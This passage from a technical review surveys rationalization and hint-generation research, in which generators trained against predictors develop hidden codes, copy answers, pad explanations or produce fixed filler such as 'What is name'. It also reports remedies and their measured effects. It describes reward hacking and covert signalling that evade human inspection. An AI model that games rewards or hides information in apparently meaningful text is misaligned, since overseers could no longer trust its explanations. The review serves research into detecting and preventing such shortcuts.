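where each $L$ is the loss of the corresponding predictor and $h$ is a margin. The penalty disappears only when the second predictor's loss is higher than the main predictor's by at least $h$. If the generator selects just a comma, the genuine evidence stays among the unselected words, the second predictor does well, and the generator pays.

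On the task built to provoke the failure, this raised accuracy from 76.4% to 80.4%. For one positive review, the rationale changed from "dark-brown/black color" to "huge tan" and "thick lacing", which describe the beer's head and the foam it leaves on the glass. On the balanced task with the label-aware generator, accuracy from the unselected words fell from 85.8% to 73.6%, while the main predictor's accuracy fell by less than two points. On full reviews, where the generator had to find the relevant passage among several topics, its selection precision rose from 68.4% to 85.7%.

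With the label-aware generator and the second predictor, people also found slightly less evidence in the words the model hadn't selected. Two evaluators saw only those words and guessed the label, so 50% accuracy would mean that nothing useful remained. Their accuracy was 63.5% with the original design and 58.0% with the revised one.

The remedy did less well when Plyler and Chi adapted it to one-sentence rationales. Its precision was lower than the plain design's on five of their eight datasets. For hotel location, its precision was 60.3%, compared with 71.0% for the plain design, although for beer appearance it was 56.4%, compared with 47.5%. One possible reason is that a single sentence rarely contains all the evidence in a review, so the generator can't avoid the penalty even when it selects the best sentence.

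### Why removing the evidence may not remove the code

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, object that a generator can select all the evidence and still convey the answer through a code. In their construction, an ordinary classifier first reads the whole review. The generator then selects the first word if the classifier predicts positive and the first two words if it predicts negative, and the predictor learns to tell these cases apart. A second predictor that reads the unselected words would expose this code. But the generator can avoid the penalty by also selecting all the evidence, which leaves the unselected words uninformative. The predictor can still base its answer on the first one or two words and ignore the rest.

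The added evidence makes a hidden code harder to see. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* proves that a rationale is optimal under the paper's training objective if it is sufficient, is short and leaves little evidence in the unselected text. A rationale that contains a code can meet all three conditions, so the proof does not rule it out.

The construction shows that such a code is possible, but not that training often produces one. Zheng and colleagues also tested two trained models on film reviews by replacing single words with near-synonyms. Human raters judged that 91 of 100 sampled replacements preserved the sentiment. Even when the prediction stayed the same, the replacement changed the selected words in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. In the less stable model, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one.

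Graduate students who knew machine learning could not anticipate these changes. After studying ten examples, they correctly matched selections to the original and altered sentences in 45 of 80 cases, close to chance. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the unstable selections could work as subtle cues. The selections could also be noise that the predictor ignores, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

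### Testing a selection against the opposite label

Another way to counter a code is to check whether the same words could just as well have come from a review with the opposite label. Chang and colleagues do this with competing generators for each class. For the positive class, a *factual* generator selects words from positive reviews and a *counterfactual* generator selects words from negative ones. Given a selection, a discriminator estimates which kind of review it came from. Both generators score well when the discriminator classifies their selection as factual.

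A full stop doesn't help the factual generator, because the counterfactual generator can select one too. But if a word like "delicious" occurs in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, the factual generator for the positive class can select it up to six times as often as the counterfactual generator. Chang and colleagues prove that the counterfactual generator's best strategy is to select each word as often as the factual generator does, up to the limit of how often the word occurs in its own reviews. The factual generator therefore does best with words that are more common in its class than in the other.

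The proof treats a review as an unordered collection of words and assumes that the generators select each word independently, so it doesn't cover codes based on word order or combinations of words. In a comparison that Liu and colleagues compiled for short rationales, the method had a higher F1 than the plain design for appearance (59.9 versus 56.2) and palate (50.9 versus 47.5), but a lower one for aroma (40.1 versus 57.3).

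*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* uses the same idea but keeps the ordinary generator and predictor. It adds an attacker, a third network that selects words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select full stops from negative reviews. The next step trains the predictor to give each label a probability of one half on the attacker's selections. Training alternates between these two steps.

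Genuine evidence should survive this because it is harder to find in reviews with the opposite label. Suppose a pattern occurs in a share $P_1$ of positive reviews, where the generator always selects it, and in a share $P_2$ of negative reviews, where the attacker always does. With equally many reviews of each kind, the predictor's best probability for "positive" is

$$\frac{P_1+\tfrac12P_2}{P_1+P_2}.$$

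For a phrase four times as common in positive reviews, this value is 0.9. The paper derives 0.75 as the lowest value for genuine positive evidence, reached when the phrase is equally common in both kinds of review. But a full stop that occurs in every review also gets 0.75, so the correction makes the code less rewarding without eliminating it. Under a logarithmic score, the loss is now 0.288 nats per review for the code and 0.105 nats for the phrase when it is present. Under an accuracy reward, the code would still be right every time.

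F1 was higher than with the plain design in all nine settings on beer reviews, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. The largest gain was from 48.8 to 57.8, for appearance with about 10% of words selected. On hotel service, F1 rose from 33.5 to 47.1. The text experiments used a single random seed, so the smallest gains may be due to chance.

The paper also measured the attacker's success rate, which was very high against the plain design and fell to around 50% with the correction, about what random guessing would give. The high rate suggests that the plain predictor relied on patterns available in both classes, although these patterns need not be meaningless. For example, if a reviewer likes a beer's appearance but dislikes its taste, the attacker could succeed by selecting the complaint about taste.

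### Slower predictors and shared encoders

The remaining remedies address the imbalance in learning speed, in which the predictor fits early selections before the generator has improved them. Liu and colleagues trained the plain design with many combinations of learning rates for the two models. Rationales were usually better when the predictor had the lower rate, and best when its rate was about a fifth of the generator's. A slower predictor has less time to fit accidental patterns. But the learning rates don't change the training objective, so if a code gives the highest score, it is still the optimum. The rates also need careful manual tuning.

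Liu and colleagues' own method avoids the tuning by giving the generator and predictor the same encoder, the part of the network that turns words into vectors, so they differ only in a small final layer. Because the encoder also processes full reviews for the generator, it can't specialise entirely in the odd fragments that the generator selects early in training. With this change, F1 rose from 72.3 to 82.8 for appearance and from 58.1 to 73.4 for aroma, but only from 65.5 to 67.0 for palate.

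The shared encoder helped most when training started badly. In the experiment described earlier, where the predictor first learned from opening sentences alone, 20 rounds of this skewed training left the plain design with an F1 of 0.6 on palate, compared with 52.9 for the shared encoder. With the planted first-word code at about 75% agreement, the plain design reached 8.8 and the shared encoder reached 51.0.

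Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that their predictor gives the same output for every uninformative rationale. The proof assumes perfectly trained models, and one step looks doubtful. They infer that if adding an uninformative word to a review doesn't change whether the generator selects the other words, it doesn't change those words' vectors either. But the final layer reduces each vector to a single selection probability, and many different vectors can give the same probability. The experiments therefore support the method better than the proof does. The method can still be improved, since adding the attacker to a shared encoder raised F1 for appearance from 50.8 to 57.7 at about 10% of words selected.

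### Pretrained language models

Most of these results come from GRUs, small recurrent networks that learn the task from scratch. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that BERT, a pretrained model with 110 million parameters, selected worse evidence than a GRU, even though it starts with some knowledge of language. On aroma, the plain design had an F1 of 41.8 with a one-layer GRU and 32.0 with BERT. The shared encoder fell from 50.2 to 39.5. A larger GRU gave better rationales, so size alone does not explain the decline.

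Yuan and colleagues also counted cases in which BERT's predictor was right although the rationale was largely meaningless. They counted a rationale as largely meaningless if it contained at most 20% of the words that annotators had marked and at least half of it was punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles and conjunctions. Such cases made up 12.4% of test reviews. Lowering the second threshold from half to 30% raised the figure to 47.7%, but much ordinary English would meet that condition. Aspects are also strongly correlated in the dataset, so a predictor can sometimes infer the aroma rating from words about appearance without any code.

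They attribute this to BERT's layers, which mix information between words until the words' vectors become too similar. They found that the vectors within a sentence vary much less in the final layer than in earlier ones, both in BERT and in two other pretrained models, ELECTRA and RoBERTa. A generator that works from these final vectors has trouble distinguishing evidence from irrelevant words, and a powerful predictor can then fit whatever the generator selects.

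Yuan and colleagues use the first seven of BERT's twelve layers as the generator and the other five as the predictor. The last two generator layers also discard irrelevant words step by step. During training, an extra term compares the predictor's loss on the rationale with its loss on the full text. With about 10% of words selected, F1 rose from 25.2 to 56.8 for appearance, from 32.0 to 64.0 for aroma, and from 29.7 to 50.2 for palate. Most of the gain remained without the full-text comparison, which suggests the changes to the generator mattered most.

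The split may weaken the guarantee that made this design attractive. The method's equations give the predictor only the selected words, but the predictor's layers normally take vectors from earlier layers. If the selected words arrive as those vectors, they may already contain information about the rest of the review, and the predictor could use evidence that the rationale does not show.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* also tested Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Given two worked examples and asked for a label and a rationale, it had an F1 of only 15.7 on appearance. Fine-tuning on the labels raised this to 60.2. The shared encoder and attacker scored 57.7 when selecting 10% of words and 82.7 when selecting 20%. The comparison is loose because Llama's rationales had no fixed length, and a result from a model of this size is weak evidence about today's best systems.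 In some replies, Llama wrote its own commentary on the review instead of only selecting words from it, and quoted a few phrases as support. The researchers had to use another language model to extract those phrases.

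## An experiment with a generator that writes its own hints

In an early direct study of the problem, Latcinnik and Berant let the generator write its own text instead of selecting words from the input. They used CommonsenseQA, which has 12,102 questions with five answer choices each. The generator, a pretrained XLNet language model, reads the question without the choices and writes a hint of a few words. The predictor uses the hint to choose an answer.

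They first checked that a useful signal could pass through so few words. In a simpler task, the questions had the form "What is a dog?" and each answer was one of six categories, such as mammal or fish. A generator based on GPT-2 wrote a single word, and the system reached 84.0% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for a model that answered directly. Without the straight-through step, accuracy fell to 61.0%.

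### Hints that the predictor ignored

In one version for CommonsenseQA, the predictor was a second XLNet that read the question, the hint and an answer choice. Trained on the answer score with only this large predictor, the system reached 70.0% accuracy, and it still reached 70.0% when Latcinnik and Berant blanked out the hint at test time. An XLNet trained without hints reached 71.0%. They call the hints meaningless but give no examples or human ratings of them.

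This result suggests that the predictor ignored the hints. If it had depended on a private code in them, blanking them out would have lowered accuracy. A predictor that starts from the same weights as the generator has little use for a hint. Some individual answers could still have changed, with the gains and losses cancelling out in the totals. The hints could also have contained a code that the predictor did not need because it duplicated what the predictor worked out for itself.

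Latcinnik and Berant also warn that a predictor with enough capacity can coordinate with the generator until words lose their original meaning. They cite the generator's meaningless hints as support, but the blanking result suggests instead that the predictor did not use the hints.

### A weaker predictor that needs the hint

Their remedy was to add a second, much simpler predictor that never sees the question. It compares the words of the hint with the words of each answer choice, using word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. For answer choice $i$, the score is

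$$s_i=\bar u^{\top}\bar v_i,$$

where $\bar u$ is the average of the vectors for the hint's words and $\bar v_i$ is the average of the vectors for the words of that answer choice. This equals the average dot product over all pairs of a hint word and an answer word. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

For the milk question, suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for kitchens and one for coldness. Let "kitchen" be (1, 0), "cold" (0, 1), "fridge" (2, 2), "oven" (2, −2), "drawer" (1, 0) and "bookshelf" (0, 0). The hint "cold kitchen" gives "fridge" a score of (2 + 2)/2 = 2. The scores for "oven", "drawer" and "bookshelf" are 0, 0.5 and 0, so the probability of "fridge" is 0.67.

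The one-word hint "fridge" does much better, giving the right answer a score of 8 and a probability of 0.997. A sensible hint can also produce a wrong answer, because the formula does not account for grammar. If "warm" is (0, −1) and "not" is (0, 0), the hint "not warm" makes "oven" the most probable answer.

The simple predictor is inaccurate on its own, so Latcinnik and Berant trained it alongside the large one. Both received the same hint, and the generator's reward was the sum of the log-probabilities the two predictors assigned to the correct answer. Latcinnik and Berant began training with the simple predictor and added the large one later.

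In the best joint model, the generator passed on the five most probable next words all at once instead of writing a phrase. The large predictor reached 70.9% accuracy with these hints and 60.7% when they were blanked out, so it had learned to use them.

However, the predictor did not need the hints to answer well. The earlier predictor scored 70.0% without a hint, almost ten points more than this one did. Joint training seems to have made the predictor rely on the hint for some of what it could have worked out itself, while leaving total accuracy about the same. This is still progress if the hint is meant as an explanation, because the visible words now affect the answer.

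### What the constraints cost

Latcinnik and Berant also tried to make the hints read more like natural language by adding a KL penalty to keep the generator close to the original XLNet and a penalty for repeating words already in the hint. The table shows the results with the simple predictor alone.

| Hint | Accuracy | Repeated words |
|---|---|---|
| Three words | 54.0% | 63% |
| Three words, KL penalty | 51.3% | 42% |
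| Three words, KL and repetition penalties | 49.0% | 19% |
| Five words | 52.8% | 78% |
| Five words, KL penalty | 52.2% | 68% |
| Five words, KL and repetition penalties | 50.7% | 14% |
| Three most probable words at once | 58.0% | None, by design |
| Five most probable words at once | 56.2% | None, by design |

The simple predictor's formula averages over the hint, so "shelf shelf shelf" scores exactly the same as "shelf", and repeating a good word doesn't lower the generator's score. For three-word hints, the two penalties together removed most of the repetition but reduced accuracy by five points. Some of the improvement was superficial, since one hint under both penalties was "music Music Music", which repeats the same word with different capitalization.

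The KL penalty did not make the phrases more coherent. Latcinnik and Berant suggest this may be because language models tend to repeat themselves anyway, so staying close to one would offer limited protection against repetition.

With the large predictor added, the penalties did not lower accuracy. Accuracy with three-word hints was 69.0% without penalties and 70.0% with both. The large predictor can get any information the hint loses from the question itself. But with both penalties, blanking out the hint lowered accuracy by only 5.0 points, about half the drop in the best model.

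Taking the most probable words all at once avoided repetition and gave the highest accuracy, but the output no longer formed sentences. The best result with the simple predictor was still 5.7 points below the 63.7% of a comparable model that passed on a vector instead of words. Latcinnik and Berant attribute the gap to the limited information that words can carry and to the difficulty of the training.

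### Lists of answers instead of reasons

Six graduate students rated hints for 50 questions, with three ratings per hint. A reasonable hint earned 1 point, a somewhat reasonable one 0.5 and an unreasonable one 0. The best joint model averaged 0.74, and three-word hints with both penalties averaged 0.72. For comparison, Latcinnik and Berant trained a generator to write the correct answer directly, without any reward from a predictor. Its hints read more naturally but scored 0.60 when limited to three words and 0.55 when allowed up to 30.

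These ratings show that the words suited the questions, but a hint could suit a question without giving a reason for any answer. For a question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water, the best joint model wrote "bath bathtub tub sink shower". For one about where to put a picture frame that isn't hung up, it wrote "shelf floor table ceiling shelves". Both hints are lists of possible answers, and the second includes the correct one, "table".

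This happens because the simple predictor's formula rewards words whose vectors lie close to the correct answer and far from the other choices, and the answer itself and its synonyms are among the closest words. Latcinnik and Berant acknowledge that with this predictor the system can be viewed as answering the question directly. In effect, the remedy stopped the predictor from ignoring the generated text but introduced a mild form of answer copying, in which the generator copies its own guess.

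Their error analysis fits this reading. Hints averaged 0.94 for reasonableness when both predictors were right (49% of questions) and 0.21 when both were wrong (23%). If a hint is mostly a guess at the answer, it should seem reasonable mostly when the answer is right.

The lists were still somewhat useful for finding errors. When asked where one would use a folding chair but not store one, the generator wrote "cupboard cabinet closet drawer room", which shows that it had missed the word "not". A hint could also mislead the large predictor. For a question about what painful thing eating lunch can cause, the generator wrote "headache headaches pain", and the predictor chose "headache". Without the hint, the predictor chose the correct answer, "heartburn".

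The simple predictor doesn't rule out a private code either. Its word vectors change during training, so the vector for "quince" could in principle drift towards the one for "fridge". Latcinnik and Berant say nothing guarantees that words will keep their meanings, and suggest that later work could use more complex predictors that aren't trained with the generator.

### Statements for a fixed question answerer

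In *Rainier* (Liu, Hallinan and colleagues, 2022), the generator writes a short statement of knowledge, such as "Vinyl is a type of plastic". A fixed question-answering model called UnifiedQA takes this statement as input along with the question. The generator's input includes the answer choices but doesn't indicate which is correct.

Training had two stages. The generator first learned to imitate statements written by GPT-3, a much larger language model. Policy-gradient training then rewarded statements that helped UnifiedQA, with a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation model. Let $m(k)$ be the margin by which UnifiedQA scores the correct answer above the best wrong one when it reads statement $k$, and let $m(\varnothing)$ be the margin without a statement. The reward before the penalty is

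$$r=\tfrac12\big[\tanh m(k)-\tanh m(\varnothing)\big].$$

Tanh maps the margin to a value between −1 and 1. A statement that turns a margin of −1 into +1 gets a reward of 0.76, and one that does the reverse gets −0.76. The second term depends only on the question, so it can't change which statement gets the highest reward. Only the fixed predictor, the imitation stage and the KL penalty can protect against shortcuts.

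The imitation stage was essential. On five commonsense benchmarks, UnifiedQA averaged 55.1% without any statements and 60.4% with Rainier's. Imitation alone gave 57.0%. When Liu, Hallinan and colleagues skipped imitation and trained only on the reward, accuracy was 53.7%, lower than with no statements. So without a meaningful starting point, training on the reward didn't produce even a shortcut that worked on new questions.

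The statements also helped four other question answerers, one of them four times as large as Rainier. This is good evidence that the statements were not a code that only the original predictor could use, although three of the four answerers were other sizes of UnifiedQA and might have the same quirks. The benefit was smaller on four benchmarks that Rainier had not trained on, where accuracy rose from 39.6% to 41.5%. Statements taken directly from GPT-3 raised it to 45.0%.

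Three experts judged 64% of the statements factually correct and 25% incorrect. They found 58% helpful and 24% harmful. Of the statements that changed a wrong answer to a right one, they judged 84% helpful, so some of the remaining 16% may have worked for reasons that people could not see.

Rainier still produced empty statements and copied answers. For a riddle whose answer was the letter "e", it generated "The end of every race is the end of every race." For a question about whether a heavy cart accelerates slowly or quickly compared with a light one, it generated a statement that the heavy cart "will accelerate slower than the light one". Rainier's objective does not penalise such a statement, and a fixed predictor rewards it as readily as a physical explanation.

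### Getting the predictor to use the text

A fixed predictor may not make the best use of a statement, so some later systems train it as well, which brings back the risk that it will ignore the text. *Crystal* (Liu, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2023) trains one model both to write the statement and to answer the question, and deliberately leaves out practice at answering without a statement. Adding such practice to the first, supervised stage lowered average accuracy from 66.2% to 65.4%, probably because the model learned to bypass the statements.

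Even without the exercise, many statements gave the answer little visible support. Three experts examined 100 of them and found that 34% supported the answer in a non-trivial way. Another 19% paraphrased the question and the answer. The rest were related to the topic without supporting any choice (31%), repeated the question (5%), or were unrelated or contradicted the answer (11%). In one case, the model correctly wrote that an anemometer measures wind speed and direction, then answered that it measures air pressure.

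Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RLAD*, trained a hint writer and a separate solver on mathematics problems. They anticipated that the writer might solve the problem itself and that the solver might learn to ignore the hints. To discourage the solver from ignoring hints, they mixed in problems without hints and gave no reward for solving them, so the solver could increase its reward only on problems that came with a hint. A KL penalty kept the solver close to its original behaviour on the problems without hints.

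On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the resulting solver averaged 42.5% with hints and 38.0% without. A solver trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did worse with hints (34.9%) than without (37.9%). The hints also raised the accuracy of o4-mini, a stronger model, from 80.4% to 85.8%. Because o4-mini wasn't used in the reward training, it can't have learned a private convention there. However, the hint writer was first trained to imitate o4-mini's hints, which may have made the writer's style easier for o4-mini to use.

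*How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) also relies on transfer between models. It trains a small model to write advice for an unchanged student model, then gives the advice to more capable students without further training.

### Keeping the answer out of the text

A hint that states the answer helps almost any predictor, so hints that transfer to other models may still state it. Qu and colleagues instructed their hint generator not to reveal the solution and used another language model to check whether it had. For the initial imitation stage, they also gave a model each hint without the problem and kept only the hints from which it never produced the answer in 16 attempts.

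In *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) include a penalty for leaked answers in the reward. Their generator rewrites mathematics questions for fixed solvers. A judge model measures how predictable the correct answer is immediately after the original question and immediately after the rewritten one. If predictability rises by more than a set ratio, the penalty applies. A useful rewrite can usually avoid it because the solver still has to work through several steps to reach the answer.

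Without the penalty, accuracy on validation questions rose early in training and later declined, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as the generator exploiting shortcuts. On one benchmark, the smallest solver finished at 59.4% without the penalty and 61.6% with it. Using a single solver instead of switching between three sizes lowered accuracy more, to 54.9%. The penalty depends on the judge to detect leaks, so it could miss a code that only the solvers can decode.

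Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, constrain the form of the text instead. Their generator must write facts as triples of subject, relation and object, which a fixed model uses to answer the question. With one 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on three sets of multi-step questions rose from 24.4% to 31.3%. The strict format limits filler, but the generator can easily put the answer in a triple, and the reward doesn't penalize this.

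Ying and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each generated fact could be derived from the facts supplied with the question, and it judged that over 80% could not. They interpret these as knowledge from the generator's weights. But they had removed every supplied fact that contained the correct answer, so a triple that merely stated the answer would usually be judged underivable too. Evidence is also hard to distinguish from the answer in factual questions. If the question asks where a director was born, a triple that gives the birthplace is both.

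In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a generator that sees the full solution writes hints for problems that a solver has failed in every attempt, and the solver trains on the hinted problems. Hints that reveal the answer or key intermediate calculations receive a fixed negative reward. Other hints receive the highest reward when about half of the solver's new attempts succeed, and no reward when all of them do. A hint that makes the problem trivial therefore gets no reward, even if the check for revealed answers misses it.

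The reward also falls when success depends heavily on the hint. For each correct solution $\tau$ to problem $x$ with hint $z$, Xia and colleagues calculate

$$\rho=\log q_\phi(\tau\mid x,z)-\log q_\phi(\tau\mid x),$$

where $q_\phi$ is the solver's probability of writing that solution. "Try factoring the left-hand side" suggests a step that the solver might have taken anyway, so $\rho$ should be small. Writing out the factors does the step for the solver, and $\rho$ should be larger. If $p_z$ is the success rate with the hint and $\bar\rho$ is the average of $\rho$ over correct solutions, they prove that the success rate without the hint is at least $p_z e^{-\bar\rho}$. With $p_z=0.5$ and $\bar\rho=1$, that is 18%.

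The version used in training, however, divides $\rho$ by the length of the solution so that long solutions don't automatically count as more dependent on the hint. The guarantee does not apply to this version, and the change could let some shortcuts through. If a hint changes only the last few words of a 600-word solution and $\rho$ is 6, the measured dependence is about 0.01 per word.

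## Generators trained against a predictor that does not change

If the predictor's weights are fixed, a given text for a given question earns the same expected reward throughout training, and the generator only has to find texts that score well. This blocks the usual way the two models develop a private code, because a comma that doesn't help the predictor at the start never becomes useful. The predictor also can't reinforce the generator's early texts by adapting to them.

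The drawback is that the predictor's quirks also stay fixed, so the generator can learn to exploit them over thousands of updates. A pretrained predictor can also use a plainly stated answer without further training. The generator can therefore still learn to produce fixed filler or copy the answer, and both have happened in training runs.

### Rewritten questions that began with the same words

In *Ask the Right Questions*, Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017) trained a generator to reword questions for a question-answering model. They used SearchQA, a dataset of over 140,000 clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, each with its answer and snippets from Google's search results. The clues have no capital letters or common words, so one about the count who wrote *War and Peace* and influenced Gandhi becomes "gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace".

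The predictor was BiDAF, a neural network that answers by copying a run of words from the snippets. Buck and colleagues trained it on the original clues and then froze it. They noted that training both models together might improve the results, but they wanted the generator to learn to communicate with a system it could not change.

The reward was the F1 score of BiDAF's answer, calculated from the words it shares with the correct answer. If the correct answer is one word and BiDAF returns a passage of $n$ words that contains it, F1 is $2/(n+1)$, so a 99-word passage scores 0.02.

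Before reward training, the generator learned to translate between six languages and then to paraphrase English questions. The questions it wrote at that stage were mostly grammatical but often left out important details. BiDAF's F1 on the test set was 31.0 (out of 100) when it was given the generator's single best rewrite of each clue, compared with 34.6 when it was given the original clues. After 100,000 steps of policy-gradient training, F1 with the rewrites rose to 36.8.

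The full system reached 45.6 by trying 20 rewrites per clue and using another network to choose among the answers. Most of that improvement came from having many answers to choose from. With a similar selection network, the generator without reward training reached 42.9.

During development, training often collapsed to a poor fixed strategy. In the extreme case, the generator could produce the same meaningless rewrite for every clue. Buck and colleagues explain that this still earns some reward because BiDAF has a strong prior about what an answer looks like, even without using the question. The snippets probably help too, since they relate to the original clue whatever the generator writes. To discourage this collapse, Buck and colleagues added a small reward for entropy, which keeps the generator's word choices varied. They report that this usually works, although too large a reward can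 make the rewrites random.

The generator partially collapsed despite the entropy reward. On the development set, 99.8% of the trained generator's top rewrites began with "What is name". Only nine rewrites had begun that way before reward training, and none of the original clues did. The Gandhi clue became "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?"

### Search techniques or filler

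In *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2018), the same researchers examined these rewrites more closely. Their average length grew from 6.3 words before reward training to 11.9 after it, while the original clues averaged 9.6. The rewrites also repeated more words, and 12.5% contained variant forms of the same word. Some contained invented forms, such as "densey" for "dense", which BiDAF could still use because it also processes words letter by letter.

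Buck and colleagues conclude that the generator had largely learned techniques that search engines already use. One of these, tf-idf, gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare across the whole collection, and repeating "gandhi" and "peace" has a similar effect. Another, stemming, reduces words to a basic form, much as the rewrite changes "influenced" to "influence". Buck and colleagues suspect that BiDAF works mainly by ranking pieces of text for relevance, so methods that help a search engine would also help BiDAF.

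This explanation fits the repeated words well. They come from the clue and change with it, so a person can still tell roughly what the question is about. But it does not explain the prefix, which is filler that stays the same whatever the clue.

Buck and colleagues speculate that the prefix appears because almost all the answers are names, whether of particular people and places or of ordinary things such as pizza. They did not test whether the prefix improves BiDAF's answers. A direct test would measure BiDAF's F1 on the original clues with the prefix added and on the rewrites with it removed. They did remove the prefix when measuring fluency, but only because its common words made the rewrites look more fluent than they were.

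One of their published examples comes close to such a test. The clue lists Tess Ocean, Tinker Bell and Charlotte the Spider, all roles played by Julia Roberts. Given the original clue, BiDAF returned her name followed by about 90 other words, for an F1 of 0.04. The rewrite added the prefix, the word "link" and a question mark, and removed the commas. BiDAF then returned only "julia roberts", for an F1 of 1. The prefix may work by making BiDAF return a short name instead of a long passage, but the other small changes could also explain this one example.

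The prefix also appeared when the input was not a question. Buck and colleagues ran the generator on image captions, and all nine rewrites they print begin with the prefix. For instance, the generator put "what is name" in front of a description of a street light and left most of the description unchanged.

### Attempts to make the rewrites fluent

Chen, Yu and Wang (2020), in *Exploring Fluent Query Reformulations with Text-to-Text Transformers and Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the reward training with the same pretrained generator and the same fixed BiDAF. Their trained generator also tended to use the word "name", but in a different position. For example, its rewrite of a clue about a Nobel laureate began with "What is" and ended with "name name". The word itself may therefore affect BiDAF's answers more than its position does, although the evidence is only a few examples, all from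 the same starting model.

Chen and colleagues tried several changes to the training. A penalty on repeated words worked poorly, and the generator earned little reward. Adding a reward for fluency brought F1 close to the original method's, but one of the resulting rewrites still rambled and repeated "old west" several times.

They had more success starting from T5, which they first trained to paraphrase questions and tidy up badly written ones. It learned almost three times as fast as the older generator and reached nearly the same F1 (about 0.37 compared with 0.38). Reward training also corrected some of its errors in meaning. For example, T5 initially turned the clue about the laureate into a fluent question about how to prove that the laureate had failed an exam. After reward training, it produced a question about which laureate had failed.

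With longer training, however, T5 also began to repeat words. At the same time, its F1 fell on the development set but not on the training set. The better starting model delayed the problem, and Chen and colleagues had to stop training early to avoid it.

BiDAF answered correctly with every rewrite of the two clues they compare in detail, including one that turned the clue into a yes-or-no question. They conclude that BiDAF can often answer as long as certain keywords are present. In such cases, the reward does not favor a grammatical question over a list of keywords.

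### Teachers that copied the solution

Unlike the question rewriter, which never received the answer, the generator that Cetin and colleagues train receives both the question and the full solution. This generator, which they call a teacher, writes an explanation that leads from the question to the solution. A fixed student model with 7 billion parameters reads the question and the explanation, and the teacher's reward depends on the probabilities the student assigns to each token (a word or part of a word).

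The first part of the reward measures how likely the student finds the solution:

$$r_{\text{solution}}=\operatorname*{avg}_k \ell_k+\alpha\min_k \ell_k,\qquad \ell_k=\log\pi_s(s_k\mid q,t,s_{<k}).$$

Here $q$ is the question, $t$ is the explanation, $s_k$ is the $k$-th token of the solution, and $\pi_s$ is the student's probability. The average covers the whole solution, and the minimum gives extra weight to its least likely token. A long solution contains many predictable words, so a crucial number has little weight in the average, only 1/400 in a 400-token solution. If that number is the least likely token, the minimum makes its weight five times as large with $\alpha=0.01$, the value Cetin and colleagues used.

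A copied solution would do very well on this measure, so the second part checks whether each step of the explanation is plausible to a student who has seen only the question and the explanation so far:

$$r_{\text{plausible}}=\operatorname*{avg}_k D_k+\alpha\max_k D_k,$$

$$D_k=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q,s,t_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_s(\cdot\mid q,t_{<k})\big).$$

The divergence $D_k$ compares the teacher's next-token probabilities with the student's. The teacher's input includes the solution, but the student's input for this comparison does not. The total reward is $r_{\text{solution}}-3\,r_{\text{plausible}}$. Unlike the usual KL penalty, the $r_{\text{plausible}}$ term penalises steps that depend on information missing from the student's input.

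Suppose the teacher begins its explanation of the milk question with "fridge". It gives this word a probability of 0.99, but the student, which has not yet seen any reasons, gives it only 0.02. If all other words count as a single alternative, the divergence is 3.8 nats. If the teacher first explains that milk spoils when warm and needs a cold place, the student may give "fridge" a probability of 0.9, and the divergence falls to 0.07 nats. The teacher can still state the answer, but the penalty is much smaller if the explanation has already raised the student's probability for it.

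To test each part of the reward, Cetin and colleagues trained new teachers with parts of it removed. They fine-tuned a new student on each teacher's explanations of about 17,000 mathematics and coding problems, then tested that student without any help on AIME 2024 and MATH 500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

| Explanations used to train the student | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
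|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 39.2% |
| Teacher with full reward | 23.3% | 82.8% | 42.4% | 49.5% |
| Teacher without plausibility term | 6.7% | 63.8% | 31.8% | 34.1% |
| Teacher without minimum and maximum | 23.3% | 79.0% | 40.0% | 47.4% |
| Edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 | 20.0% | 82.0% | 37.8% | 46.6% |

Without the plausibility term, the teacher learned to repeat the solution. In one printed example, the problem is to find how many sheets of paper are needed to print a document on both sides. The teacher's "explanation" is the official solution, copied almost word for word with its headings and code. Cetin and colleagues attribute the strategy's success to pretrained language models' tendency to repeat text they have just processed, a tendency the fixed student already had.

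Students trained on these copies did worse than the same model with no such training. One likely reason is that they learned to begin by writing out a finished solution, which they didn't have at test time. The drop on AIME 2024 is a single problem out of 30, but the drop of more than ten points on MATH 500 is much harder to attribute to chance.

The second shortcut was padding. When Cetin and colleagues removed the minimum and maximum from the reward, the explanations became almost twice as long as DeepSeek-R1's edited reasoning, and many of the extra steps restated earlier ones. Padding raises the reward because it dilutes the penalty for a difficult step. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token explanation has a divergence of 3.8 nats and the others have none. The average is 0.0038, and adding 1,000 predictable tokens halves it. The weighted maximum adds 0.038 in both cases, so when it is included,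 the same padding reduces the total penalty by less than 5%.

This shortcut did much less damage than copying, since the students still averaged 47.4%. Even with the full reward, the explanations were 39% longer than DeepSeek-R1's, but much of the extra text consisted of checking the solution in other ways.

Explanations from the generator trained with the full reward also helped a 32-billion-parameter student, whose average rose from 53.2% to 73.2%. This is some evidence that the generator did not merely exploit quirks of the 7-billion-parameter student. But the two students belong to the same model family and may share some of those quirks.

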